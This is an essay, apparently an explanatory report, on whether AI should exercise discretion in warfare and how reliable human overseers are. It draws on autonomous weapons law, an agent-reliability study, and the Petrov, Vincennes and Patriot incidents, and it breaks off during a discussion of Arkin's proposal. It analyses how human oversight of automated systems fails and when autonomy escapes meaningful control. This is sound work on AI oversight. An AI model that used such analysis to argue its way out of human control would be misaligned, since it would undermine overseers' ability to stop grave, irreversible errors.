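# Whether AI should use its own discretion in war, and whether people can be trusted to oversee it

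## The two claims and the terms needed to weigh them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, select targets. Weapons that choose their own targets are older than modern AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 of them in 2017, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles, followed simple rules, and had a human supervisor who could switch them off. Militaries have since begun to base some targeting on machine learning, which is software that picks up patterns from data instead of following written rules.

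Two claims recur in the debate over how much discretion AI should have in war. One is that nobody understands AI well enough to let it decide for itself. The other is that the people who would decide instead, or oversee it, are themselves unreliable. Both may be true, though people often use them to argue opposite sides. If both are true, putting a person in charge is no more a guarantee of safety than leaving the decision to AI.

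### Six tasks, and how much the machine decides

"Managing national security" is too broad a phrase to argue about. It covers at least six tasks, and AI can play a different part in each.

| Task | What AI may contribute | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flags signs of an incoming attack | A false alarm, or a missed attack |
| Intelligence analysis | Searches images, speech and text for people, vehicles and intentions | A false belief on which others act |
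| Target selection | Scores or ranks people and buildings for attack | A strike on the wrong person or place |
| Planning | Generates and ranks courses of action | A bad plan, which staff may still have time to revise |
| Weapon release | Triggers a strike on something that its sensors have picked out | Immediate harm, with no later check |
| Nuclear launch | Could advise on a launch or, if a state allowed it, order one | Mass killing, and probably retaliation |

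Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. In intelligence analysis, a face-recognition tool may match the wrong person, while a tool that summarises intercepted radio traffic may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. An error in either may go no further than the analyst who reads it. But if the same false match is used to put a person on a strike list, someone may die, even though the software is no less accurate.

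Discretion means freedom to choose an action that no person has specified or approved in advance, and it comes in degrees. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as a radar signature or the shape of a type of tank. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses the same definition, which includes landmines. A missile that hunts for one type of radar has a little discretion, because a person has fixed the kind of target and left open only which radar it strikes, where and when. Wood and colleagues describe a much freer design, "full mission autonomy", in which a commander gives the system a broad goal and it plans its own attack.

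A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or plans, and a person makes the decision. Formally, the system has no discretion, but whether it has any in practice depends on how the person treats its recommendations.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop can watch the system and stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running, though somebody still decided to switch it on, where, and for how long. An overseer is anyone whose job is to approve, check or stop what an AI system does.

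These labels describe an arrangement that may or may not work. For a person on the loop to have real control, the ICRC requires that they know what is going on, have enough time to step in, and have a working means of doing so, such as a communication link. Someone supervising a self-driving car, for example, may see the road clearly and have good brakes but still brake too late.

More human involvement is not always safer. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this case in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. The example is good but narrow. Few decisions to attack resemble a catapult launch, where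 each launch is much like the last, no enemy is trying to confuse the computer, and engineers know exactly what a good launch looks like.

### The case against AI discretion

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Errors in war are grave and often irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet say well enough beforehand when an AI system will fail.
3. Where errors are grave and irreversible, a system should act on its own discretion only if people can say beforehand when it will fail.
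4. So AI should not, for now, act on its own discretion in war.

There is little reason to doubt the first premise. The law partly determines what counts as an error. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, and proportionality is the duty to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Both depend on circumstances that can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make without knowing where or when any will fall.

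The second premise depends on the difference between reliability and predictability. Reliability is how often a system does what people want under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what it will do, including in new conditions. For example, if a car never starts on freezing mornings, its owner can check the forecast and take the bus. A car that starts every day but cuts out on the motorway about once a year, for no reason any mechanic can find, is more reliable but less predictable. Most parents would rather put their children in the first car because they know when it will fail.

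A weapon's mechanism can be reliable and predictable even when its user cannot predict the results. In the ICRC's example, a landmine may go off every time something heavy enough treads on it, but the people who laid it cannot know who will tread on it, or when. Every autonomous weapon leaves its user with some of this uncertainty about results. Machine learning adds uncertainty about the mechanism because of its opacity, which is the difficulty of telling from a model's workings why it produced an output. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing and is therefore unlawful.

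People can sometimes predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. They predict their colleagues from long acquaintance, without any theory of their colleagues' brains, and testing can make an opaque model predictable in a similar way. But testing is less helpful for conditions that nobody thought to test, which are common in war and sometimes created by an enemy to make the system fail. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The amount of experience a system learned from also matters. The software in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues convert into less than ten hours of film. The conversion somewhat understates the training, since well-chosen stills show far more variety than continuous footage,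 but it gives a sense of scale.

Some of this ignorance is measurable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. One of their measures, outcome consistency, captures much of the difference between the two cars. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and the model's score is the average over all tasks.

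Suppose two AI agents each succeed 90% of the time over ten tasks. Agent A always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the tenth, so it gets a perfect consistency score of 1. Agent B succeeds on nine attempts out of ten at every task, and scores 0.64. Once people know which task to withhold from agent A, they can let it do the other nine unsupervised, but they have to supervise agent B on all ten because it could fail at any of them.

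Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Their overall measure, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. But models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures, which is close to what the second premise is about, improved in customer service but not in the general tasks. These results aren't evidence about weapons, but they do show that a system can become much more capable without becoming much easier to predict. Average scores also don't show how bad the worst failures are. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic.

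The third premise is the one most open to dispute. Armies let soldiers use their own discretion, even though nobody can predict when a given soldier will fail. A defender of the premise can reply that armies have centuries of experience of how soldiers fail, that they can punish the guilty, and that one soldier's misjudgement is not repeated in every unit at once. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a comparison with people, which the four steps leave out.

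The argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a system's reliability should be judged for a particular task and user. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship at sea may pass that test while a drone that looks for fighters in a town fails it.

### A claim that can expire

The argument depends on its second premise, which the word "yet" limits to the present. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, were not reliable enough "today" for fully autonomous weapons, but he allowed that such weapons might later prove critical to national defence. Better testing or better models could make the second premise false, probably one task at a time.

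Campaigners for a permanent ban have reason to worry about basing their case on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, observe that under this argument, machines that can tell them apart become acceptable. The view that machines should never decide to kill does not have this problem. Peter Asaro, quoted in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, rejects "an automated system making the decision to take a human life" as a matter of morality, dignity, justice and law. Because his objection does not depend on how well machines perform, it still applies if they turn out to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and anyone who holds his position has to accept that.

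Some positions mix the two. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and that ban would cover fewer weapons as understanding improved. It also holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate the task to a machine, a requirement that would remain however much machines improved.

### The case against relying on people

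The argument about people has the same shape.

1. Human decision-makers in war also fail gravely.
2. People who oversee AI fail in further ways of their own.
3. An arrangement that is open to grave failures of both sorts is no safe default.
4. So human control is no safe default.

The argument supports letting AI decide only with the further premise that the AI does better than the people at the task in question. AI is hard to predict, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can yet be sure of this. The argument also combines three complaints about people, which need different evidence.

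One complaint is that people make bad decisions. Tired or frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people, and analysts pass off guesses as facts. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Assessing this complaint requires a record of human decisions made without AI and an estimate, which is usually missing, of what a machine would have done with the same information.

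A different complaint is that people check machines badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The ICRC adds the "moral buffer", where operators shift responsibility for a decision onto the machine. Evidence that people make mistakes in general does not establish either problem, since an otherwise careful analyst may still approve whatever appears on a screen. Testing the complaint requires comparing the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Even a clear result would not settle what to do about it. Kahn looks to training, testing and doctrine, which armed forces can impose on their members more easily than most employers can. And since automation bias occurs only when there is a machine to defer to, it is as much a reason to remove the machine as to remove the person.

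The last complaint is that people in charge may act in bad faith. They may order crimes, or use a capable system against their own citizens, as in the mass domestic surveillance that Amodei fears. The relevant evidence is the history of unlawful orders and of how well courts, legislatures and disobedient soldiers have restrained the people who gave them, not experiments on attention. Skill at oversight does not help, because an official who means harm and checks every output will do more damage than a careless one.

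### Four questions for any case

The usual example of a good overseer is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's warning of American missiles. But a single success or disaster is weak evidence for either claim. Any case involving both people and AI raises four questions: who erred, who could have caught the error, how fast and how widely it could have spread, and what the outcome should be compared with.

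Keating retells an incident, reported by CNN in September 2026, that shows how hard these questions can be to answer. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was "entirely false". Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake.

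The analyst was wrong at least to pass the report on. It is unclear how much the software was at fault, because CNN's account does not cover how the analyst used it. Everyone who handled the report before the planes took off had a chance to catch the error. Someone eventually caught it, but how they did so is not public. This was one false report about one ship, yet one of CNN's sources thought it "almost started a war". Other errors could spread further, because the same flaw can recur wherever the same program runs. Panellists at a workshop of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) also warned that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict too quickly for people to intervene.

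We still need to compare the incident with what might have happened without AI. The analyst might have written the same false report more slowly, never suspected the ship, or overlooked a real shipment the following week. Schneider, who knows the work, thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. She may well be right, but a single incident cannot show it. We would need to compare how many false reports analysts produce with AI and without it.

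## People and automated warnings in 1983, 1988 and 2003

Three older incidents are much better documented than the false report about the Chinese ship. In each, an automated system tracked something in the sky, and people had minutes at most to decide whether it was an attack. None of the systems used machine learning, so the incidents are better evidence about people than about modern AI.

### Petrov's five missiles

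Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. His centre checked warnings from Oko, a new network of Soviet satellites that monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. A false alarm was especially dangerous that month because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders suspected that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

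The computer reported one launch, then four more. Petrov described the scene in a 2004 interview that the Sun Journal carried. A red light flashed "START!", and 120 technicians and officers looked up at his desk. He had written the emergency procedure himself, and it required him to confirm the attack to his superiors at once. They would then have had about 12 minutes to decide what to do.

Petrov rang them and said the alarm was false. His main reason was that his training had led him to expect an American first strike of hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Soviet ground radars had also picked up nothing, although missiles so early in their flight would have been below the radars' horizon. He also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most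 of his time adjusting Oko's software, which the Soviet Union had put into service before it was fully ready.

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm went off. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Oko's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, and it normally did, but near the autumn equinox the same angle made this reflection possible. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the year before. If so, nobody working with Oko had encountered it before.

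Petrov reasoned well, but he also needed luck. If more clouds had been in the right place, the computer might have reported two hundred launches, and his best reason to doubt the alarm would have become a reason to believe it. An earlier American false alarm had looked just as Petrov thought a real attack would. Forden and colleagues recount that on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike into a computer at the US warning centre in Colorado. American leaders found the mistake by checking the raw data from their own satellites, which showed no launches.

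His rule could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since one might open with only a few missiles. In January 1995 a single rocket alarmed Russian radar operators. It was carrying instruments to study the Northern Lights, but on radar it looked like an American submarine missile, on a path suited to a nuclear explosion meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. Forden and colleagues think Russian leaders were reassured mainly by their satellites, which showed that no missiles had left the American missile fields.

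Petrov never claimed to have been certain. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, thirty years later, he put the odds at 50-50. He also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm. That is only his opinion of his colleagues, but if he was right, the Soviet Union avoided the wrong answer its procedure called for only because he happened to be on duty.

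It is much less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and at least three more levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision to act. The Soviet Union also seems to have built its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so its leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov didn't know how his superiors would react, and telling them the truth was still the best thing he could do. Investigators were less impressed with him than later admirers were, and reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm.

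### How the crew of the Vincennes came to report a dive

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles, and which taped the radar's measurements second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared those tapes with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The table gives local times, with distances in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres).

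| Time | Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | Just airborne | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | Announced a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two guns jammed |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles |
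| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | Held fire and sent more warnings |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The mistake began about three minutes after take-off, when the sailor in charge of identification read a military transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. A transponder answers a radio query with a code, and the airliner's sent a civilian code throughout the flight. Fogarty concluded that the military code had probably come from a different aircraft. The sailor had to adjust the range of the query by hand to follow a moving target, and he had left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The atmosphere that day carried signals unusually far, so a military plane parked at the airfield could have answered. The main Aegis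 computer never linked the military code to the airliner, but the sailor had already reported an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and someone soon put that label on the large screen.

Most of the other evidence fitted an airliner about as well as a fighter. The plane came from an airfield that both used. It was 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable the crew had. Its pilots didn't respond to the warnings, but they were busy with the climb and probably weren't listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The ship detected no fighter radar, but the captain, Will Rogers, knew that F-14s could fly with their radar off. Once the crew believed the plane was an F-14, they could explain away almost any evidence against it.

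The plane's altitude should have been harder to explain away, because an aircraft about to attack at close range would be more likely to dive than to climb steadily towards cruising height. But in the last half-minute before the order to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to call out that the plane was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. He had reason to be agitated, because the ship was under fire and turning so hard that books fell off the desks, and he feared that the officers were forgetting about the aircraft while they dealt with the gunboats. Navy medical specialists suggested that the error came from "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit.

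Fogarty allowed for a simpler explanation, that the man had read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and the remedies differ. Training might help a crew question its expectations, while a better display would make the numbers harder to confuse. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. To see whether a plane was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small display, wait, and read it again. Faulty memory added to the confusion. One supervisor was sure that the plane had been at 7,800 feet, which the tapes show was its height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

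Other people had the chance to correct the mistake. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed on the report of a dive as fact. He later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he trusted. Another officer called out that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. About 18 miles away, the captain of the USS *Sides* judged that the same aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. Still, his judgement suggests that not every crew would have made the same mistake.

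In the inquiry, the American military judged its own conduct, and it recommended no discipline for anyone. The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, and mainly blamed Iran. Crowe had a stake in the matter, because he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

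Aegis measured the plane's altitude correctly, but it could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and the Navy had never claimed it could. If someone had set it to fire automatically at any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings, it would have killed the same 290 people.

### Patriot's missiles that were aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US and its allies deployed about 60 batteries of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and hit at least eight. According to Fox News, they also shot down two friendly aircraft, an American fighter and a British one, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery.

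The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed what had gone wrong. Patriot's software had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The second mistake was especially dangerous because Patriot batteries had permission to defend themselves against such missiles. They were not generally tasked with shooting down planes in this war, so they would have had little reason to fire if the software had classified the aircraft correctly.

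A transponder query should have exposed the error, but the military identification system "performed very poorly". It had also done poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery could also be "very much alone", in the Board's words, because the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were so weak.

This left only the operators to check the system's decisions, and the Army had taught them to trust Patriot's software. The operating procedure was largely automatic. The Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require something like this, since nobody can examine dozens of missiles one by one. But in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

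When there are 41,000 friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles, even very accurate software can be dangerous. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would still report about four false missiles, so nearly a third of the 13 "missiles" on the operators' screens would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one in 200 of the reported missiles would be friendly aircraft. An operator trained for that larger war has good reason to trust the screen, but doing so in the smaller war could kill allied pilots.

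The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, and SpaceNews summarized its finding as Patriot having too much autonomy. That is fair, but more human control would have helped little without better information. If the screen shows a missile, the transponder query fails and there is nobody else to ask, an operator who overrules the software is guessing. The public summary also doesn't describe what each operator saw or thought, and the Board admitted that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. Given these gaps, and because the crews' deference was partly Army policy, it would be unfair to blame the deaths simply on automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments.

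### The same habit, with opposite results

Petrov in 1983 and the *Vincennes* crew in 1988 both let their expectations outweigh their instruments. Petrov expected a real attack to be enormous, so he correctly disbelieved a report of five missiles. The crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Their instruments correctly showed a rising altitude, but they disbelieved this or failed to notice it, and misreported the measurements. In 2003, by contrast, people went along with a machine that was wrong.

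In these three cases, asking whether any evidence was independent of the original report would have been more useful than following a fixed rule. Neither "trust your judgement" nor "trust the instruments" would have given the right answer in all three. In 1979, American leaders had satellite data that the training tape could not affect. On the *Vincennes*, the aircraft's altitude was available a few feet from the people who needed it. The Patriot crews had almost no independent evidence. Petrov knew the software, and he knew that the radars had detected nothing, though this was weak evidence so early on.

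Someone in Petrov's position today might not know the warning system's flaws. Petrov knew Oko's because he worked on its rules, but modern AI is opaque. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises this opacity as a danger for nuclear weapons in particular. The advocacy group ARI similarly argued in a 2026 proposal to Congress that engineers can in principle trace a fault in Aegis or Patriot through the system's rules, but can't do this with a trained model. In practice, the Defense Science Board had trouble establishing the causes of even Patriot's failures. Still, an overseer who can't know where the software is weak has one less way to catch its mistakes.

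### Why famous rescues mislead

Chatham House found a recurring reliance on people as gatekeepers in case studies of nuclear false alarms. Petrov's story understandably encourages this reliance, though we know the story because it ended well and was dramatic. Cases chosen this way provide little evidence of how people usually perform.

In a hypothetical group of 100 officers who each face one false alarm, half recognise it and half report a real attack. If senior commanders catch every mistake, there is no war, and the 50 mistaken officers each have an embarrassing report in a secret file. Of the 50 who were right, one or two eventually give interviews. Anyone who knew only the interviews would conclude that officers are excellent judges of false alarms, although this group did no better than chance. If a mistake had led to nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it. Petrov's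 own case stayed secret for ten years.

Another defect of the Cold War record is that it contains only false warnings, because no nuclear attack ever came. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would always have been right. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the people who disbelieved the alarms would have recognised a real attack, which the warning systems were built to detect.

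Famous disasters are just as unrepresentative. To judge how often naval crews mistake airliners for fighters, we would also need to know how often they identify aircraft correctly, and there is a little information about this. In the month before the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, killing 290 people, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. On 8 June a warship's challenge caused a British Airways flight to turn into the path of another airliner, but the ship didn't fire. A fair comparison between people and machines would have to include the days when nothing went wrong and nobody held an inquiry. This record also helps to explain what the crew of the *Vincennes* expected, since almost every aircraft challenged that month was military.

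### The argument from speed

One possible objection is that, although people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, some attacks leave them no time to do so. If a ship detects an incoming missile at 27 kilometres, and the missile is flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it will arrive in 27,000 ÷ 300 = 90 seconds.

The crew has only part of the 90 seconds to decide. Suppose that the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and that the ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point after 80 seconds, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so it must launch by the 75th second. After the radar's 10 seconds, the crew has 65 seconds to decide.

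A missile flying at 1,500 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound at high altitude, would reach the 3-kilometre point after 16 seconds. The radar and the interceptor would still need a total of 15 seconds, leaving the crew one second to decide. The missile is five times faster, but the crew has one sixty-fifth of the time because the radar and interceptor take just as long as before. Larger attacks also leave less time for each decision. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together and an operator takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, there is time to approve only six.

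In some attacks, a person can't approve each shot, and requiring approval would mean accepting the hit. A person can still stay on the loop, supervising the system and able to intervene, as with most of the older defensive systems.

In a 2026 podcast, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave an example of this kind in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he was discussing Golden Dome, a planned missile defence that would put American weapons in space. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, but an autonomous response would be low risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also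 said that Anthropic, which was then refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons, had offered to make an exception for this case.

Michael's example is persuasive, but the 90-second limit is a weaker argument for autonomy than it seems. A person can say yes or no in 90 seconds, and Rogers decided in less time than that once the airliner had come within about ten miles. But a person may be unable to find out anything in that time that isn't already in the machine's data, and without new information, their approval adds little. The case for autonomy here rests at least as much on Michael's other point, that a mistake would have minor consequences.

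It probably would be, if the machine shoots only at the missile. If it had wrongly intercepted the Norwegian rocket of 1995, scientists would have lost some instruments. If "response" meant firing back at the country that seemed to have launched the missile, a mistake could start a war. The two are easy to confuse because both happen in the same few minutes.

### From missiles to people

How far the argument extends depends mostly on what else the target might be. A track on a ship's radar might be an attacker, with probability *p*, or something harmless. On average, firing saves more lives than it takes if *p* × (deaths if the attack succeeds) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (deaths if the target was harmless). If a harmless target would have nobody aboard, the right-hand side is zero, and even a small chance of an attack justifies firing. But if the target might be an airliner with 290 people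 aboard, and a successful attack would kill 30 sailors, *p* has to be above 290 ÷ 320, or about 91%. A captain may put the crew's lives first, and the law does not simply add up deaths. Even so, the captain needs to be much surer when a harmless target might have people aboard, and having little time to decide does not make the identification more certain.

The *Vincennes* crew also thought they were firing at an attacker. The Patriot batteries in effect made the same mistake, while doing exactly the work for which autonomy is supposed to be safest. Michael's reasoning works better in space than in the air over Iraq because there are fewer people in space. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and he asked who could oppose it. Few people would if it posed no risk to friendly helicopters.

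Attacks on people on the ground usually differ from missile defense in two ways. First, speed and path reveal a good deal about what a missile is, but they don't distinguish a fighter from a farmer. Second, the attacker chooses the moment in most planned strikes. If an analyst takes an extra hour to check whether the man in a house is the right one, the man may leave. That can be a military loss, especially if he is about to launch a rocket, but it is not the same as letting a missile hit a ship.

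Close combat is the hardest case for anyone who wants to limit the argument about speed to missiles. A soldier who turns a corner and meets an armed man may have less time than a crew facing a fast missile, and a machine might react sooner. But the machine would also have to recognise a surrender, and a mistake would kill someone who was giving up. A machine that was fast but lacked this judgement would speed up unlawful killing as well as lawful killing.

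An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues more broadly that if an enemy lets its machines decide and act without approval, an army that waits for people will always be slower. The piece applies this mainly to cyber defence, where attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within hours, and is much more cautious about lethal force. That distinction seems right. Software that repairs a computer network by itself can usually undo a bad repair. An army that selects people to kill faster than it can check them may gain an advantage, but part of that speed will come from skipping the checks.

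ARI also makes an argument that people often confuse with the one about speed. When an enemy jams the radio link, a drone can't ask anyone for permission, however much time there is. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also the one where a mistake is most dangerous, since nobody can call the drone back. Unlike the argument about incoming missiles, it could apply to attacks on people. But the drone's owners can program it to break off when it loses contact, and they would then usually lose a mission and perhaps a drone.

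ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. The exemption covers roughly the right systems. The five-second delay is worth having because it would let an operator stop an obvious mistake, but it would be too short to check anything. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the threat, and he never looked at the altitude himself.

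Sometimes the better answer is to change the deadline for a decision. After Iran Air 655, Fogarty recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, so that ships would have less reason to suspect them. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Neither measure depends on faster human judgment or better machines. The same approach matters most for nuclear weapons, over which some governments have promised to keep human control. If a country's leaders believe that a first strike would destroy their missiles on the ground, a person or a machine has only a few minutes to judge a warning. If enough of their missiles would survive, the leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes.

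## Ronald Arkin's proposal for machines that follow the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that soldiers' unreliability is a reason to develop autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, he thinks robots could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in battle.

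Arkin gives six reasons why robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers. Robots don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure what they are looking at. They feel no fear or anger. They don't have to distort new information to fit what they expect, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done. They can have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and they can combine information from many sources faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes, and its presence might deter some.

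The point about self-protection is the most persuasive. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber or a panicking father may die. If a robot guards the checkpoint alone, the army can let it wait, at the risk of losing it. An attack that destroyed only the robot would kill nobody but the attacker, so in the earlier comparison of expected deaths, shooting first could not save lives. It could if soldiers or civilians were near the robot, as they usually are at a checkpoint.

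But a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage, because its operator is somewhere safe. Better sensors can also inform a person, and a camera can record a crime without being attached to a weapon. The reasons to let the machine itself decide are its speed and its lack of emotions and fixed expectations. Arkin could reply that distance may also make operators less reluctant to kill. He describes operators in Nevada bombing Afghanistan and Iraq, and worries that killing from so far away becomes "numbed killing".

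### What American troops reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. It was the first of these surveys to cover ethics. The answers were anonymous, and Arkin reports these among others:

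| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

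About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Well over a third of the troops thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents.

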